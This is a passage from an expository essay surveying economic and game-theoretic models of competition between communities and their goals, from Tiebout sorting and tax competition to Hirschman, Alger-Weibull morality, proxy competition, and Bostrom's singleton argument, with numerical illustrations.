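In one version, residents value public spending at θᵢ × ln Gᵢ minus the tax they pay, where Gᵢ is their own region's spending plus α times their neighbour's. A region with a higher θ wants more spending, and each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Local governments ignore the benefit to their neighbours. The centre counts it but has to spend the same in both regions. If the two values of θ are 5 and 4, the centre does better once α passes about 0.12. If they are 7 and 2, separate choices remain better until α reaches about 0.9. So when regions want very different things, sharing one policy makes sense only if the spillover is large.

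### Getting stuck in the wrong place

Economists later tried to turn Tiebout's sketch into a general theory. In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Bewley (1981) proved rigorously that, under certain assumptions, people settle into a stable pattern in which nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. But those assumptions are so special that the local public goods are essentially private ones. Using a series of examples, he showed that when the assumptions are relaxed in various ways, a stable pattern might not exist, or might be wasteful. He concluded that Tiebout's idea does not lead to a satisfactory general theory.

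A wasteful pattern can last because no one person can fix it. *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout* (Stiglitz 1982) describes two islands, one with a long beach and the other with a good ski hill. By chance, the skiers settled on the beach island and built a poor artificial hill, while the swimmers settled on the other and made do with a poor beach. Suppose the artificial hill is worth 4 to each skier and the real one, with a road and lifts, would be worth 10. A skier who moved alone would find no road or lifts, making the hill worth nothing to her, so she stays where she is. Everybody would gain if the two populations swapped islands.

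Somebody could organise the swap, such as a developer who founds a new community. Stiglitz doubted that developers could keep enough of the benefit to make this worthwhile, since residents who have seen the plan can carry it out without them. Agrawal and colleagues explain that economists got an efficient result by assuming many competing developers who charge people to join their communities and aim only for profit. They call this a benchmark and think it generally unrealistic. The result also gives little support to groups with goals of their own, because it treats communities as firms. Such groups may still have an advantage when people are stuck, because a founder who badly wants a ski village to exist might organise the move without making a profit.

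A community can also do badly for years without losing population. In *Absurdities of the Tiebout Model*, on the blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan mocks the idea that competition makes local governments efficient. By that logic, he says, if cities have not adopted school vouchers, public schools must work better than any alternative. A companion post points out that dissatisfied residents cannot take their land and houses with them. Suppose a town wastes $1,000 a year of each household's taxes. At an interest rate of 5%, buyers will pay about $20,000 less for a house there. A family that leaves takes the loss when it sells, the next family gets a cheaper house, and the town still has the same number of taxpayers.

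Falling house prices give owners a strong reason to complain. Stiglitz notes that even people without children may want good local schools, to protect the value of their homes. Renters may have the opposite incentive, since better services can push up their rents. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a minority of informed movers may be enough to put pressure on local governments, just as competitive markets depend on a minority of informed customers who shop around.

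### Market failure by the back door

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn thinks the resemblance to a market counts against competition between governments. *The Selection Principle and Market Failure in Systems Competition* (Sinn 1997) starts from what he calls the selection principle, that governments have taken on the jobs that markets do badly. Making governments compete over those jobs therefore brings the market failure back. He supports this argument with three models.

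One of Sinn's models is about public goods that can become crowded, such as roads. Suppose a road costs 100 a year however few lorries use it, and each lorry adds 1 in wear and delay. Two countries with half-empty roads will each try to attract the other's traffic with a lower toll, until the toll falls to 1 and neither can recover the 100. In another model, redistributive taxes act as insurance against bad luck. If people can move once they know their luck, the lucky go to countries with low taxes and the unlucky to countries with high benefits, so the most generous country ends up with the highest bills. The remaining model is about quality standards. If buyers cannot judge a product's quality, governments may compete by relaxing the rules for their own producers. The result is a race to the bottom, in which rivals each lower a standard that all of them would prefer to keep. Sinn (2001),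 in *The New Systems Competition*, predicted that this kind of competition would probably erode the European welfare state.

His principle works best as a guide to which jobs need common rules. With road tolls, insurance and safety standards, people broadly agree on what they want, but competition prevents them from getting it. The principle is less useful for deciding whether a town should spend its spare money on music or sport. Governments also do some things for bad reasons, such as habit or the influence of a lobby, and losing residents may force them to stop. Sinn accepted that competition forces inefficient governments to improve.

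Conviction might also slow a race to the bottom. A community that believes in a generous safety net may keep it and accept that some rich residents will leave. But if they keep leaving, fewer people will live under its values.

### Taxes that drive people and money away

*Fiscal Decentralization with Distortionary Taxation* (Brueckner, 2004) weighs Tiebout's gains against the losses from tax competition in a single model. Each community pays for its services by taxing business capital, which can leave. If every 1% increase in the tax rate drives away e% of the capital, an extra dollar of services costs residents 1/(1 − e) dollars. For example, if e is 0.2 and a town raises its tax rate by 10%, it loses about 2% of its capital and collects only about 8% more. Residents still pay for the full 10%, mostly through lower wages, so each extra dollar of services costs them $1.25. They stop spending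 when the last dollar of services is worth $1.25 to them, although that dollar costs the country as a whole only $1, because the capital that leaves one town goes to another.

In Brueckner's simulations, half the people wanted more public services than the other half. Separate communities did better than central provision when the two groups wanted very different amounts and capital did not respond much to taxes. When capital responded strongly, central provision did better regardless of how different the groups were. Capital also gathered in the communities that wanted few services, which raised wages there and lowered them in the communities that wanted more.

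A common rule on taxes could remove much of this loss and still leave communities free to spend as they liked. *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (2016) argues that in the European Union, under certain conditions, local taxes with central rules do better than a single EU tax. The loss may also be small. Oates describes a simulation by Ian Parry in which competition over a tax on capital usually cost only about three cents per dollar of revenue, and became a benefit when officials tended to inflate their budgets. Competition need not make communities alike either. *Strength in Diversity* (Garcia-Milà, McGuire and Oates, 2017) found that American states have kept strikingly different tax and spending systems.

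Helping the poor is harder. In the model Stiglitz analysed, a community that tries to redistribute money away from one group soon loses that whole group. *Majority Choice of Tax Systems in Single- and Multi-Jurisdictional Economies* (Calabrese, Epple and Romano, 2015) models which taxes people would vote for. With a single government, voters chose property and income taxes and gave some of the money to poorer households. With several governments and free movement between them, people sorted themselves by income. Income taxes disappeared in most versions of the model, and rich communities relied heavily on a head tax, which charges everybody the same amount, because it kept poorer households out. So people who are meant to sort by goals may sort by income instead.

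Oates concluded that central government should have an important role in helping the poor. Agrawal and colleagues describe an option that still lets each community decide how generous to be, in which the centre pays part of every dollar that the community gives to poor people. If a community fears attracting more poor residents and so treats each dollar of help as costing $1.25, a central contribution of 20 cents per dollar brings that cost back to $1.

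### Waiting for somebody else's results

Competing groups are supposed to learn from each other, but this gives each of them a reason to wait for another to experiment first. Suppose testing a new way of teaching bricklaying costs 6, and the result is worth 5 to each of three school networks. Together they would gain 15 from spending 6, but none of them will spend 6 to gain 5.

In a model by Steven Callander and Bård Harstad (2015), districts that experiment with policies choose ones that other districts will not want to copy, because each would like the others to run their own experiments. This creates a further problem, since the districts' policies end up further apart than they should be and everyone learns less. Callander and Harstad suggested letting districts experiment first and then having the central government impose one policy on all of them, so that the districts compete to have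 their policy chosen.

This makes sense when districts mostly want the same thing and are looking for the best way to get it. It would be a bad way to settle a disagreement between exam families and trades families, since the losers would have to give up their goal. In the bricklaying example, the city could instead pay slightly more than 1 towards the test, on condition that the network publishes the results. Differences in goals also make waiting less attractive, because the trades network cannot expect the exam network to test a bricklaying course.

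### Leaving or complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit (leaving a group) from voice (trying to change it from within). He warned that exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Suppose that 30 of a school's 100 families want a better head teacher, and that the governors will replace the current one if they receive 25 complaints. If ten of the 30 families move their children elsewhere, only 20 are left to complain, and the school may survive losing a tenth of its income. The head teacher therefore keeps the job, but would have been replaced if nobody had been able to leave.

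But as Hirschman also recognised, people listen more carefully to complaints from someone who might leave, and loyalty can keep members in a group long enough to complain. His 1993 essay on East Germany describes how exit and voice strengthened each other in 1989, when the flight of thousands of people helped to set off mass protests by those who stayed. Exit does the most damage when leaders do not notice a problem until the people who would have complained have gone. Elected governors, or a rule that families must be asked why they are leaving, would help leaders notice sooner. People who cannot leave have an even greater need for a vote inside their group, because its leaders do not have to worry about losing them.

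### Proposals for competition under common rules

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) ends with a plan for competition between ways of life. He argued that people are too different for any one community to be best for all of them. A utopia should therefore be a framework in which anyone can found a community, join one that will accept them, or leave. The state would only enforce contracts and protect people against force, theft and fraud. Communities could be as strict as their members liked, even imposing rules that Nozick thought no state should impose on everybody.

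People who move to another community have to accept all its policies together. If people disagree about ten yes-or-no questions, it takes 1,024 communities to offer every combination of answers. The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger proposed a way round this, called functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions. Each jurisdiction would do one job, such as running schools or supplying water, and would tax its own members and answer to their votes. Neighbours could belong to different jurisdictions. Twenty jurisdictions, two for each question, could then cover all ten, and a family could change its school authority without moving house. This works better for schools than for policing, where one household's choice affects everybody in the street. Frey and Eichenberger wanted a constitution that would stop existing governments from blocking new jurisdictions.

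The blogger Scott Alexander described a more colourful version of Nozick's plan in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard discovers an empty group of islands and gives a ship to any group that wants to found a community. Conservative Christians, libertarians and people who want to lose weight each get an island with their own rules. A central government, UniGov, has a short list of jobs:

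- It stops communities from making war on each other, using an army that they all pay for.
- It stops them from harming each other in other ways, for example by emitting carbon.
- It makes sure that no community has to receive films, broadcasts or technology that it does not want.
- It gives a free ticket out to anyone who wants to leave, and punishes communities that try to keep people in.
- It enforces strict laws on how people raise children.
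- It charges extra tax to people who grow up at the expense of a high-tax community and then leave to avoid paying.

Alexander doubted that this would work in the real world, because there are no empty islands left and because very few Americans move for political reasons. They can move to another state by renting a room there, and many would prefer Canada's policies, but they have jobs, friends and families where they are. He saw more promise in subcultures and online communities, which people can join without leaving home.

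Vitalik Buterin has also written in favour of letting many communities try different ways of living. His 2024 essay on plurality, a set of ideas associated with the economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discusses ways for people from different groups to make decisions together, including quadratic voting. Everyone receives the same number of credits, and casting n votes takes n² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit and three votes take 9. People then tend to cast votes in proportion to how much they care. In the example where 60 people would gain 1 from policy A and 40 would gain 3 from policy B, B would win by about 120 votes to 60. Two separate communities would do better still, with a total gain of 180 instead of 120. Quadratic voting is therefore most useful for questions that people must settle together, such as what the common rules should be.

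### Who enforces the rules

All of these proposals need someone who can enforce the common rules against even the strongest group. UniGov's army has to be able to defeat any community, and probably any alliance of communities, so it could also force its own goals on all of them. That makes the enforcer a central authority, but it differs from central direction because it is supposed to decide what no group may do and let each group choose its own goals.

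How much freedom this leaves depends on the rules. A ban on violence rules out very few goals, but a rule that every child must pass examinations in ten subjects at sixteen would leave the trades network little time to teach trades. The hardest rules to limit are those about harm to outsiders. Earlier in the same essay, Alexander argues that once governments may ban things that cause indirect harm, every side can claim that its opponents' way of life causes some. One person wants to ban religious schools because their pupils may grow up to commit hate crimes, and another wants to ban gay marriage because it may spread disease. Alexander thought that such arguments never end, yet UniGov will have to settle them to stop communities from harming each other. It can easily measure carbon emissions, but it would struggle to decide whether an island that teaches children to despise their neighbours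 is harming those neighbours. The whole population needs a single answer to such questions, so Arrow's problem applies again.

Children raise the same difficulty inside a group, since they did not choose the group and cannot easily leave. Nozick accepted that somebody would have to make sure they learned about other ways of life, and that some communities would object. In Alexander's version, a UniGov teacher gives every child a class about the other islands and explains how to leave. A devout community might reasonably suspect that whoever writes the class does not share its faith. Without the class, though, a mistreated child might never learn that she can leave. Limiting the class to the child's right to leave, where to ask for help and what the other communities are like would give the enforcer less influence over what children believe.

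Some adults cannot leave either, because they are ill, in debt or caring for a parent, or because no other community will take them. Alexander therefore had UniGov run a capital city that admits anyone. The capital would probably attract the people whom other communities least wanted, and those communities would have to pay for its housing and care through their taxes. If they could refuse, each would be better off leaving the cost to the others, so the enforcer would also have to make them pay.

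## Models of which goals survive competition

Even if common rules let each group choose its own goal, most people end up living under the goals of the groups that grow. In models by economists and game theorists, groups win by being patient, well informed or stubborn, by dealing mostly with people like themselves, or by doing well on whatever measure decides success. A good goal helps a group only if it brings one of these advantages.

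### Patience and accurate beliefs

Suppose two religious orders each own half of a country's wealth and earn the same return on it. One spends 4% of its wealth each year and the other spends 5%. The ratio of the frugal order's wealth to the other's then grows by a factor of 0.96/0.95 each year. After 100 years the ratio is about 2.85, so the frugal order owns 74% of the wealth. After 200 years it owns 89%.

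In economic terms, the frugal order has a discount factor of 0.96, meaning that it values a pleasure expected next year at 96% of the same pleasure today. The other order's factor is 0.95. If each doubling of spending adds the same satisfaction (log utility), the orders spend exactly 4% and 5% of their wealth each year. The calculation doesn't depend on what they buy, so the order that shrinks could be spending its money on food for the poor and the other on gilded ceilings.

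Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied complete markets, in which people can insure against or bet on every possible event. They proved that in these markets, only people's discount factors and beliefs determine who survives in the long run and whose spending shrinks toward zero.

To see how beliefs matter, suppose the two orders are equally patient but disagree about the weather. Wet years come 60% of the time. One order knows this, while the other thinks wet and dry years are equally common. Each spreads its bets in proportion to the chances it believes in. The ratio of the well-informed order's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, in a wet year and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, in a dry one. After 60 wet years and 40 dry ones, the well-informed order owns 88% of the wealth. Even if it spent 5% of its wealth a year and the other spent 4%,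 it would own 72%.

One advantage of competition is that groups with false beliefs about the world lose ground. Blume and Easley also showed that, all else equal, the winners are people who update their beliefs correctly on evidence, provided they did not rule out the truth at the start. But a group that is right about the weather can still be wrong about what to live for, and bets on the weather don't test its goals.

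Selection for accuracy can make the population's combined judgement worse. Suppose the true chance of a wet year is 60%, and one order puts it at 55% and the other at 70%. While they are equally rich, the average of their views is 62.5%, which is closer to the truth than either view. As the more accurate order takes over, the average falls towards 55%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that in standard models the most accurate person wins, so the benefit of balancing opposite errors disappears. It also gives conditions under which the crowd can stay wise, in an economy where some people's beliefs partly follow the market's view.

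Real people cannot insure against everything. Blume and Easley found that in such incomplete markets their conclusions may fail, and people's tastes, as well as their patience and beliefs, can affect who survives. For example, an anxious group that cannot buy insurance may save more than a confident one and come to own more. So goals can affect which groups survive, but the better goals won't necessarily gain.

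Incomplete markets may still be preferable, because complete markets let people with wrong beliefs bet away everything they will ever own. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to rank financial systems when people's beliefs differ, and used it to argue that restrictions such as borrowing limits can be worthwhile. A city might similarly limit how much a school network can lose in one bad year, so that a single misjudgement does not remove the network's goal from the city.

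### Goals that make rivals back down

A group can also do well because its goal changes how its rivals behave. The economist John Vickers (1985), and later Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), showed that a firm's owner may earn more profit by hiring a manager who wants something other than profit.

Suppose two firms make the same product. The price is a − Q, where Q is the total number of units they make, and each unit costs c. If a − c is 30, the profit on each unit is 30 − Q. When both managers want only profit, each firm makes 10 units and earns 100. Neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output, because if its rival makes 10 units, it earns (20 − q) × q by making q units, which is highest when q is 10.

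Now one owner, Anna, rewards her manager for sales as well as profit, so he acts as if each unit brought in 6 more than it does. The other owner, Ben, still wants only profit. Ben's manager knows that Anna's manager will sell aggressively, and he cuts back to 8 units because selling more would push the price too low. Anna's manager makes 14.

| Who rewards sales | Units made by Anna and Ben | Profits of Anna and Ben | Consumer surplus |
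|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 10 and 10 | 100 and 100 | 200 |
| Anna only | 14 and 8 | 112 and 64 | 242 |
| Both owners | 12 and 12 | 72 and 72 | 288 |

Anna gains by distorting her manager's goal with a reward for sales. Ben then does the same, because he earns 72 if he does and 64 if he doesn't, and neither can gain by dropping the reward. Both owners would prefer a rule that banned rewards for sales, but it would hurt buyers. When both owners reward sales, the sum of profits and consumer surplus (what the product is worth to buyers beyond what they pay) rises from 400 to 432.

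If firms grow according to their profits, a firm that seeks only profit can lose to one that also values sales. Groups with strong convictions may have a similar advantage. If everyone knows that the founders of the trades network will open a school in every district whatever it costs, a rival may decide not to build its own schools, even if they would have been better.

The surviving goal benefits outsiders only in some settings. If Anna and Ben were countries making missiles, the extra output would make everybody less safe. Fershtman and Judd also found that when firms with similar products compete by setting prices, the owners want managers who care less about sales. Both firms then charge more, which hurts buyers.

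The strategy also depends on rivals knowing about the goal. If Ben's manager had not heard of the sales bonus, he would still make 10 units, while Anna's manager would make 13. Anna would then earn 91, less than the 100 she would have earned without the bonus. A conviction that people hold openly and could not easily fake is therefore more useful in competition than a secret one.

### When like meets like

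People often cannot see what their partners care about. In models where this is true and people meet at random, selection favours those who care only about their own payoff. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) asked what happens when people are more likely to meet others with the same preferences.

In their model, people from a large population meet in pairs, and types of people who earn more become more common. Write π(x, y) for what a person earns by doing x when the partner does y. A person with a degree of morality κ, between 0 and 1, acts to make

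(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

as large as possible. The left-hand part is the person's own payoff, and the right-hand part is what the person would earn if both partners did the same thing. Someone with κ = 0 is selfish. Someone with κ = 1 follows a version of Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only in ways they could want everyone to act.

For example, suppose two partners share a workshop. Each unit of work brings each of them 6, and doing x units takes x²/2 in effort from the worker. Selfish partners do 6 units each and end up with 54 each, after subtracting effort. Partners with κ = ½ do 9 units each and get 67.5, and fully moral partners do 12 and get 72.

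Which type becomes common depends on the index of assortativity, Alger and Weibull's term for how much more likely members of a rare type are to meet one another than other people are to meet them. Suppose nearly everyone is selfish, and a few newcomers do 9 units of work each. If the newcomers meet each other half the time, they average 58.5, against 54 for the selfish majority, so their numbers grow. If they meet only by chance, they nearly always get a selfish partner and average 49.5, so they die out.

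Alger and Weibull proved that the degree of morality that survives equals the index. They worked out the index for several kinds of meeting:

- For full siblings who each copy one parent at random, it is ½. For half-siblings it is ¼.
- If a child copies a parent only 80% of the time, and otherwise a random adult, it falls to 0.32 for full siblings.
- If 30% of new business partnerships are between former schoolmates and the rest form at random, it is 0.3.
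- If 40% of young hunters move to a randomly chosen community before joining a hunting team, it is 0.6.

When people sort into groups by shared values, generous habits can survive inside a group whose members mostly deal with each other. If people move at random or deal mostly with strangers, generous people lose out. Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be quite moral within the family and quite selfish in an anonymous market. A right to leave a group could therefore strengthen or weaken cooperation, depending on whether people who leave look for others like themselves.

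The morality that survives is also narrow. Two robbers who split the takings fairly would fit the model, because it leaves out their victims. And a moral partner is not always better than a selfish one. In an example that Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull, people do best when partners choose different roles, but everybody in one country chooses the same role. A selfish visitor would take the other role out of self-interest, which would give each local partner the best possible result. A fully moral visitor would take it only some of the time, because the result would be disastrous if both partners always did, so the locals would rather meet the selfish visitor.

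### Competing on a poor measure

Schools, hospitals and scientists usually compete on measures that only partly reflect what people want from them. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, built a computer model of this problem. In the model, a hundred people share a goal and compete on a measure of it, which he calls a proxy. Those who score badly may lose their places.

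Braganza represents each person's way of working as an angle. In his main example, the measure and the goal are 45° apart. Somebody who puts in effort e at an angle θ from the measure scores e × cos θ and contributes e × cos(45° − θ) to the goal. A teacher who works only on exam technique (θ = 0°) therefore contributes 71% as much to her pupils' education as a teacher who puts the same effort directly into their education (θ = 45°), while the second teacher scores 71% as much on the measure as the first.

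In each round, people decide how hard to work. They want to score above a threshold, and they mind falling below it more than twice as much as they enjoy being above it. Newcomers then replace some of those below it, having learned the winners' way of working with small random changes. Braganza made competition more intense by raising the share of people who fell below the threshold.

In a version of the model where people cared only about their scores, the average way of working drifted towards the measure, and it drifted faster when competition was fiercer. This happened because people who happened to learn score-chasing habits lasted longer. It is the same problem as Goodhart's law, but it arises without anyone trying to cheat or deciding to neglect the goal. Fierce competition also made some people give up, especially those whose way of working served the goal. Some talented people below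 the threshold contributed more to the goal than some people above it.

Too little competition was also bad, because people did little work and nothing kept the most talented in their jobs. After 100 rounds, scores and contributions to the goal were both highest when about 60% of people fell below the threshold. That figure depends on the model's settings, so it is not a target for real schools, but it is plausible that both measures would rise and then fall as competition increases.

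Braganza then let people care about the goal for its own sake, and the drift stopped before everybody was chasing scores. A simpler calculation suggests why. Suppose people work only out of conviction, so their effort is proportional to how much it contributes to the goal. Their score is then proportional to cos(45° − θ) × cos θ, where θ is the angle between their work and pure score-chasing. This is 0.71 for both a pure score-chaser and someone who ignores the score, but 0.85 for someone halfway between. People in the middle win because they care enough to work hard and still score well enough to stay. In the full model, people also work to beat the threshold, which favours score-chasing.

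This gives groups with a mission another advantage besides the extra effort that Besley and Ghatak described, because their members' convictions slow the drift towards whatever the success criterion rewards, though they don't stop it. In Braganza's model, once competition passed its best level, people were less happy and did less work overall without serving the goal any better. He calls this lock-in because the pressure to compete can keep people from serving the goal even when they all want to.

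A related result in the economics of pay is that the worse a measure is, the less employers should make pay depend on it. A city that finds enrolment a poor guide to good teaching could likewise guarantee each network most of its budget and let only a small part depend on enrolment.

### Contests that use up the prize

Competitors also spend money and effort on winning, and much of it may benefit nobody else. The American economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of this in 1980. Several rivals compete for one prize. Each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, and none of them gets its spending back, whether it wins or loses.

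Suppose two equal school networks compete for a contract worth 100 to each, and each network's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on advertising. If both spend 1, each comes out 49 ahead on average. If one spends 9 while the other still spends 1, the first wins 90% of the time and comes out 81 ahead on average. Each therefore has a reason to spend more until both spend 25, which together is half the value of the contract. With n equal rivals, total spending is (n − 1)/n of the contract's value, so five networks spend 80% of it and each comes out only 4 ahead on average.

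The networks would gain from a common cap on spending. With two networks and a cap of 5 each, each would net 45 instead of 25. Whether the city gains depends on what the networks spend the money on. If they can win pupils only by teaching better, the spending may benefit the city, but if they win pupils with leaflets and a new sign, the cap leaves more money for teaching.

The contest also favours the group that most wants to win. Suppose the contract is worth 200 to the character network, because its leaders believe that every other kind of school damages children, and 100 to the trades network. The character network spends about 44, the trades network spends about 22, and the character network wins two-thirds of the time. The odds would be the same even if its leaders were wrong about the other schools, since the model depends only on how much each side wants the contract. Given equal resources,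 then, a group that wants to convert everybody has an advantage over one that is content with its current members.

### The case for a single coordinating power

If a group's success depends on things other than the merit of its goal, competition may eventually eliminate goals that nearly everybody values. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that in some circumstances only a single power over the whole world could prevent this.

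He began by questioning whether past progress is a good reason to trust competition. Suppose life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before intelligent life evolved there. The people on the remaining planets would look back on a long record of success, just as we do. So the record alone doesn't show that success was likely, and even if it was, conditions may change.

Bostrom described two ways competition might change people who have copied their minds onto computers. In one, the copies find it efficient to hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, including arithmetic, language and even decisions about their own lives. The least human-like systems take business from the rest, until the world is full of clever, productive systems and nobody is conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but do nothing except dull work, because those that spend time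 on music or friendship fall behind.

He argued that people enjoy such things today partly because our wishes don't match what would spread our genes. If people wanted above all to have as many descendants as possible, men would queue up to donate to sperm banks. Our tastes developed under older conditions, and humans reproduce too slowly for selection to have changed them much. Selection could act much faster on minds that copy themselves instantly, so slow reproduction would no longer protect these tastes.

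Bostrom considered the hopeful possibility that art and play might survive because they advertise hidden strengths, as a peacock's tail does. But much of this display in nature serves to attract mates, which copied minds may not need. Minds may also find ways to prove their abilities that use fewer resources, just as lenders already look at bank statements more than at expensive watches.

He saw two ways to prevent these outcomes. Society could try to stop such competitors from arising, but that might require banning all experiments, and some people already alive would gladly give up leisure to get ahead. Society could also change what makes a group successful. Suppose a mind that does nothing but work produces 110 for every 100 that a music-loving mind produces. If the two kinds are equally common, taxing each worker 5 and giving each music-lover 5 leaves both with 105, and the workers no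 longer take over.

If a single country protected music this way, it would fall behind a neighbour made up entirely of workers, because its economy would produce an average of 105 per mind while the neighbour's produced 110. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton" could keep such a policy going, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. It might be a world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of states, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced.

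He also did not think that people who valued music could be relied on to protect it with their own money. Their descendants might stop caring about music, or powerful rivals might take the money. And if a million people want music to exist in the distant future, each can leave the others to pay for it.

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes the same danger in everyday terms. Alexander uses Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, as a name for competition that forces everyone to give up something valuable to stay competitive. He imagines an island of rats who enjoy composing music. Once the island is full, a sect that drops music and spends the time looking for food loses slightly fewer members each generation. Eventually no rat composes anything, and no single rat can change that, even if they would all prefer the old island.

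Alexander named four things that have held such processes back so far. Some people have more resources than they need. There are physical limits, such as how hard a worker can be driven before output falls. Many competitions reward serving other people, and governments and customs stop some of the worst behaviour.

The third of these matters most for the design of a competition, and Alexander thought it fragile. In his example, a coffee plantation has to please its customers and keep its workers, so it cannot let the quality of the coffee or its wages fall too far. But it has no reason to protect customers from a pesticide that raises the yield and harms them without their knowledge, or to please its workers if a robot can pick the coffee. A school network will likewise look after families as long as it needs their fees.

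Alexander also doubted that a community could protect itself by isolating itself, since outside rivals would eventually beat it with better armies or cheaper goods. He hoped instead for a "gardener" to oversee the whole world, probably a superintelligent machine that shared human values.

A ban on force that binds every group answers part of this argument. Suppose two islands start out equal, and the one that gives up music grows by 2.5% a year while the musical one grows by 2%. After 300 years the musical island has only 19% of the total wealth. But if the ban holds, it is about 380 times richer than when it started, and its people may be content. Bostrom anticipated this case and still called it a disaster, because the other island would have used up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. Whether one agrees with him depends on whether one cares about the people who want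 music or about how much of the universe has music in it.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that Alexander was too pessimistic because he seemed to assume that everyone is completely selfish. It suggests that the outcome could change if people were only 95% selfish. In the workshop example, raising the degree of morality from 0 to 0.05 gets the partners only about a tenth of the way from the selfish result to the best one. But a small amount of goodwill could do much more where a few honest people are enough to start a boycott or enforce a custom.

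### The danger of fixing the wrong goal

A singleton, a world power that had closed off every challenge to its rule, would make the weakness of central direction permanent. In the example of the five groups, an authority that picked one goal had a 30% chance of picking a good one, but it could later admit a mistake or lose its citizens to a neighbour. Nobody could replace a singleton, and its citizens would have nowhere else to go.

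The disagreement depends on how much of the future's value competition would preserve compared with a permanent power. As a rough calculation, suppose the future is worth 100 if everyone lives under a good goal for ever and nothing if everyone lives under a bad one. If a permanent power picks blindly and has a 30% chance of picking a good goal, it is worth 30 on average. That is better than competition if competition would erode people's goals until the future was worth only 20, but worse if competition would leave 40. No one knows these numbers. Bostrom did not claim that the bad outcomes would happen by default, and he accepted that a singleton would raise the risk of an oppressive regime that was both global and permanent.

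Alexander also saw a trade-off between the waste of uncoordinated competition and the danger of tyranny. He liked the idea that a king who has already won every contest can act for the good of all, though he knew that some kings had abused their power. But even a king has to compete for the loyalty of the generals and officials who carry out his orders, and he has to keep them happy so that they do not support someone else.

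The calculation changes if the choice of goal can wait. Suppose people spent 50 years keeping the world safe and comparing different ways of living, and competition destroyed 5% of the future's value in that time. If the delay raised the chance of picking a good goal from 30% to 50%, the average value would rise from 30 to 47.5.

Some writing about superintelligent AI in 2025 and 2026 proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of society that is on the way to an excellent future without anyone having to know yet what that future is. It compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can see that a good education will leave more choices open. A society in this state would have wealth, scientific knowledge, ways of avoiding war and very little risk of catastrophe. It would keep many futures possible and arrange public debate so that better arguments tended to win. This approach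 avoids designing a perfect society in advance, which people have repeatedly done badly, but offers more direction than solving each urgent problem as it comes up.

Competition between groups could be part of such a plan. One suggestion from the discussion is to keep many kinds of society going, let them change, and set up rewards so that the ones that make people better off grow. This resembles Bostrom's taxes and subsidies, except that several goals would remain. People would have to agree on what counts as better off, at least well enough to design the rewards. Economists' results about market efficiency don't settle this, because a market can be efficient, in the sense that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and still leave billions of people in poverty.

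The proposal also requires these arrangements to be hard to overturn, so it too needs an enforcer who might seize control. The groups could limit the enforcer to a veto over irreversible acts and also make its power expire unless they renew it. Regular renewal votes would add a risk, because the strongest group might block renewal to end the veto.

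## Computer simulations of competing communities and ideas

Braganza's model has a hundred people who differ in talent and habits and keep reacting to one another. That is too much to follow on paper, so he ran the model on a computer. Other researchers have simulated competing towns, political ideals and scientific theories for the same reason.

### What a simulation adds to a proof

Suppose five families live in a ring of houses, and each uses either the exam network or the trades network. Once a year, every family looks at its two neighbours and switches only if both use the other network. Two families start in the trades network. If they live next door to each other, nobody ever switches. If an exam family lives between them, both trades families switch to exams in the first year, and the family between them switches to trades. In the second year that family switches back, and the trades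 network has no pupils left.

*Aggregation in agent-based models of economies* (Page, 2012) uses rings like this one to show how a total can leave out what decides the outcome. Both versions start with two trades families out of five, so a model that tracked only the total would get one of them wrong. Many proofs in economics describe a resting point, where nobody wants to change anything, and treat people as alike to simplify the algebra. A simulation can give everyone different neighbours and wishes and follow them year by year to see whether they reach a good resting point or get stuck somewhere worse.

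The weakness of simulations is that small choices by the programmer can greatly affect the results. If the families in the ring decide one at a time, and the one in the middle goes first, three families end up in the trades network for good. Unlike a proof, which covers every case that meets its assumptions, a simulation covers only the cases somebody has run. Miller and Page (2007), in *Complex Adaptive Systems*, describe a test of a well-known model of world population. A search program that could change any of the model's 96 settings by up to 10% raised the forecast for 2100 from 4 billion people to 28 billion.

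### Why unstable politics can help people sort

Miller and Page give a small example of people getting stuck. Two towns have three residents each, and each town votes on whether to serve red or green chile at its annual picnic. In both towns two people prefer green and one prefers red, so both serve green. The two red-chile lovers have no reason to move, because the other town's picnic is the same. If one of them moves anyway, on a whim, her new town is split two against two, and sooner or later it serves red. The two green-chile lovers there then move to the other town, and all six residents get the chile they want. The new pattern is also more stable, since one more person moving on a whim would not change either town's majority.

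Kollman, Miller and Page (1997), in *Political Institutions and Sorting in a Tiebout Model*, built a much larger version. Each town decides eleven yes-or-no questions, and each citizen cares about each question to a different, randomly chosen degree. In every round the towns choose their policies, then the citizens look around and move to the town they like best. After a fixed number of rounds, the researchers add up how happy everyone is. When there was only one town, and so nowhere to move, the ways of choosing policies ranked as follows, from best to worst:

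1. a separate referendum on each question
2. two parties, with the winner's whole programme becoming policy
3. several parties, with the policy a blend weighted by their votes
4. more than two parties, with the winner's whole programme becoming policy

With several towns the order reversed, and referendums became the worst method.

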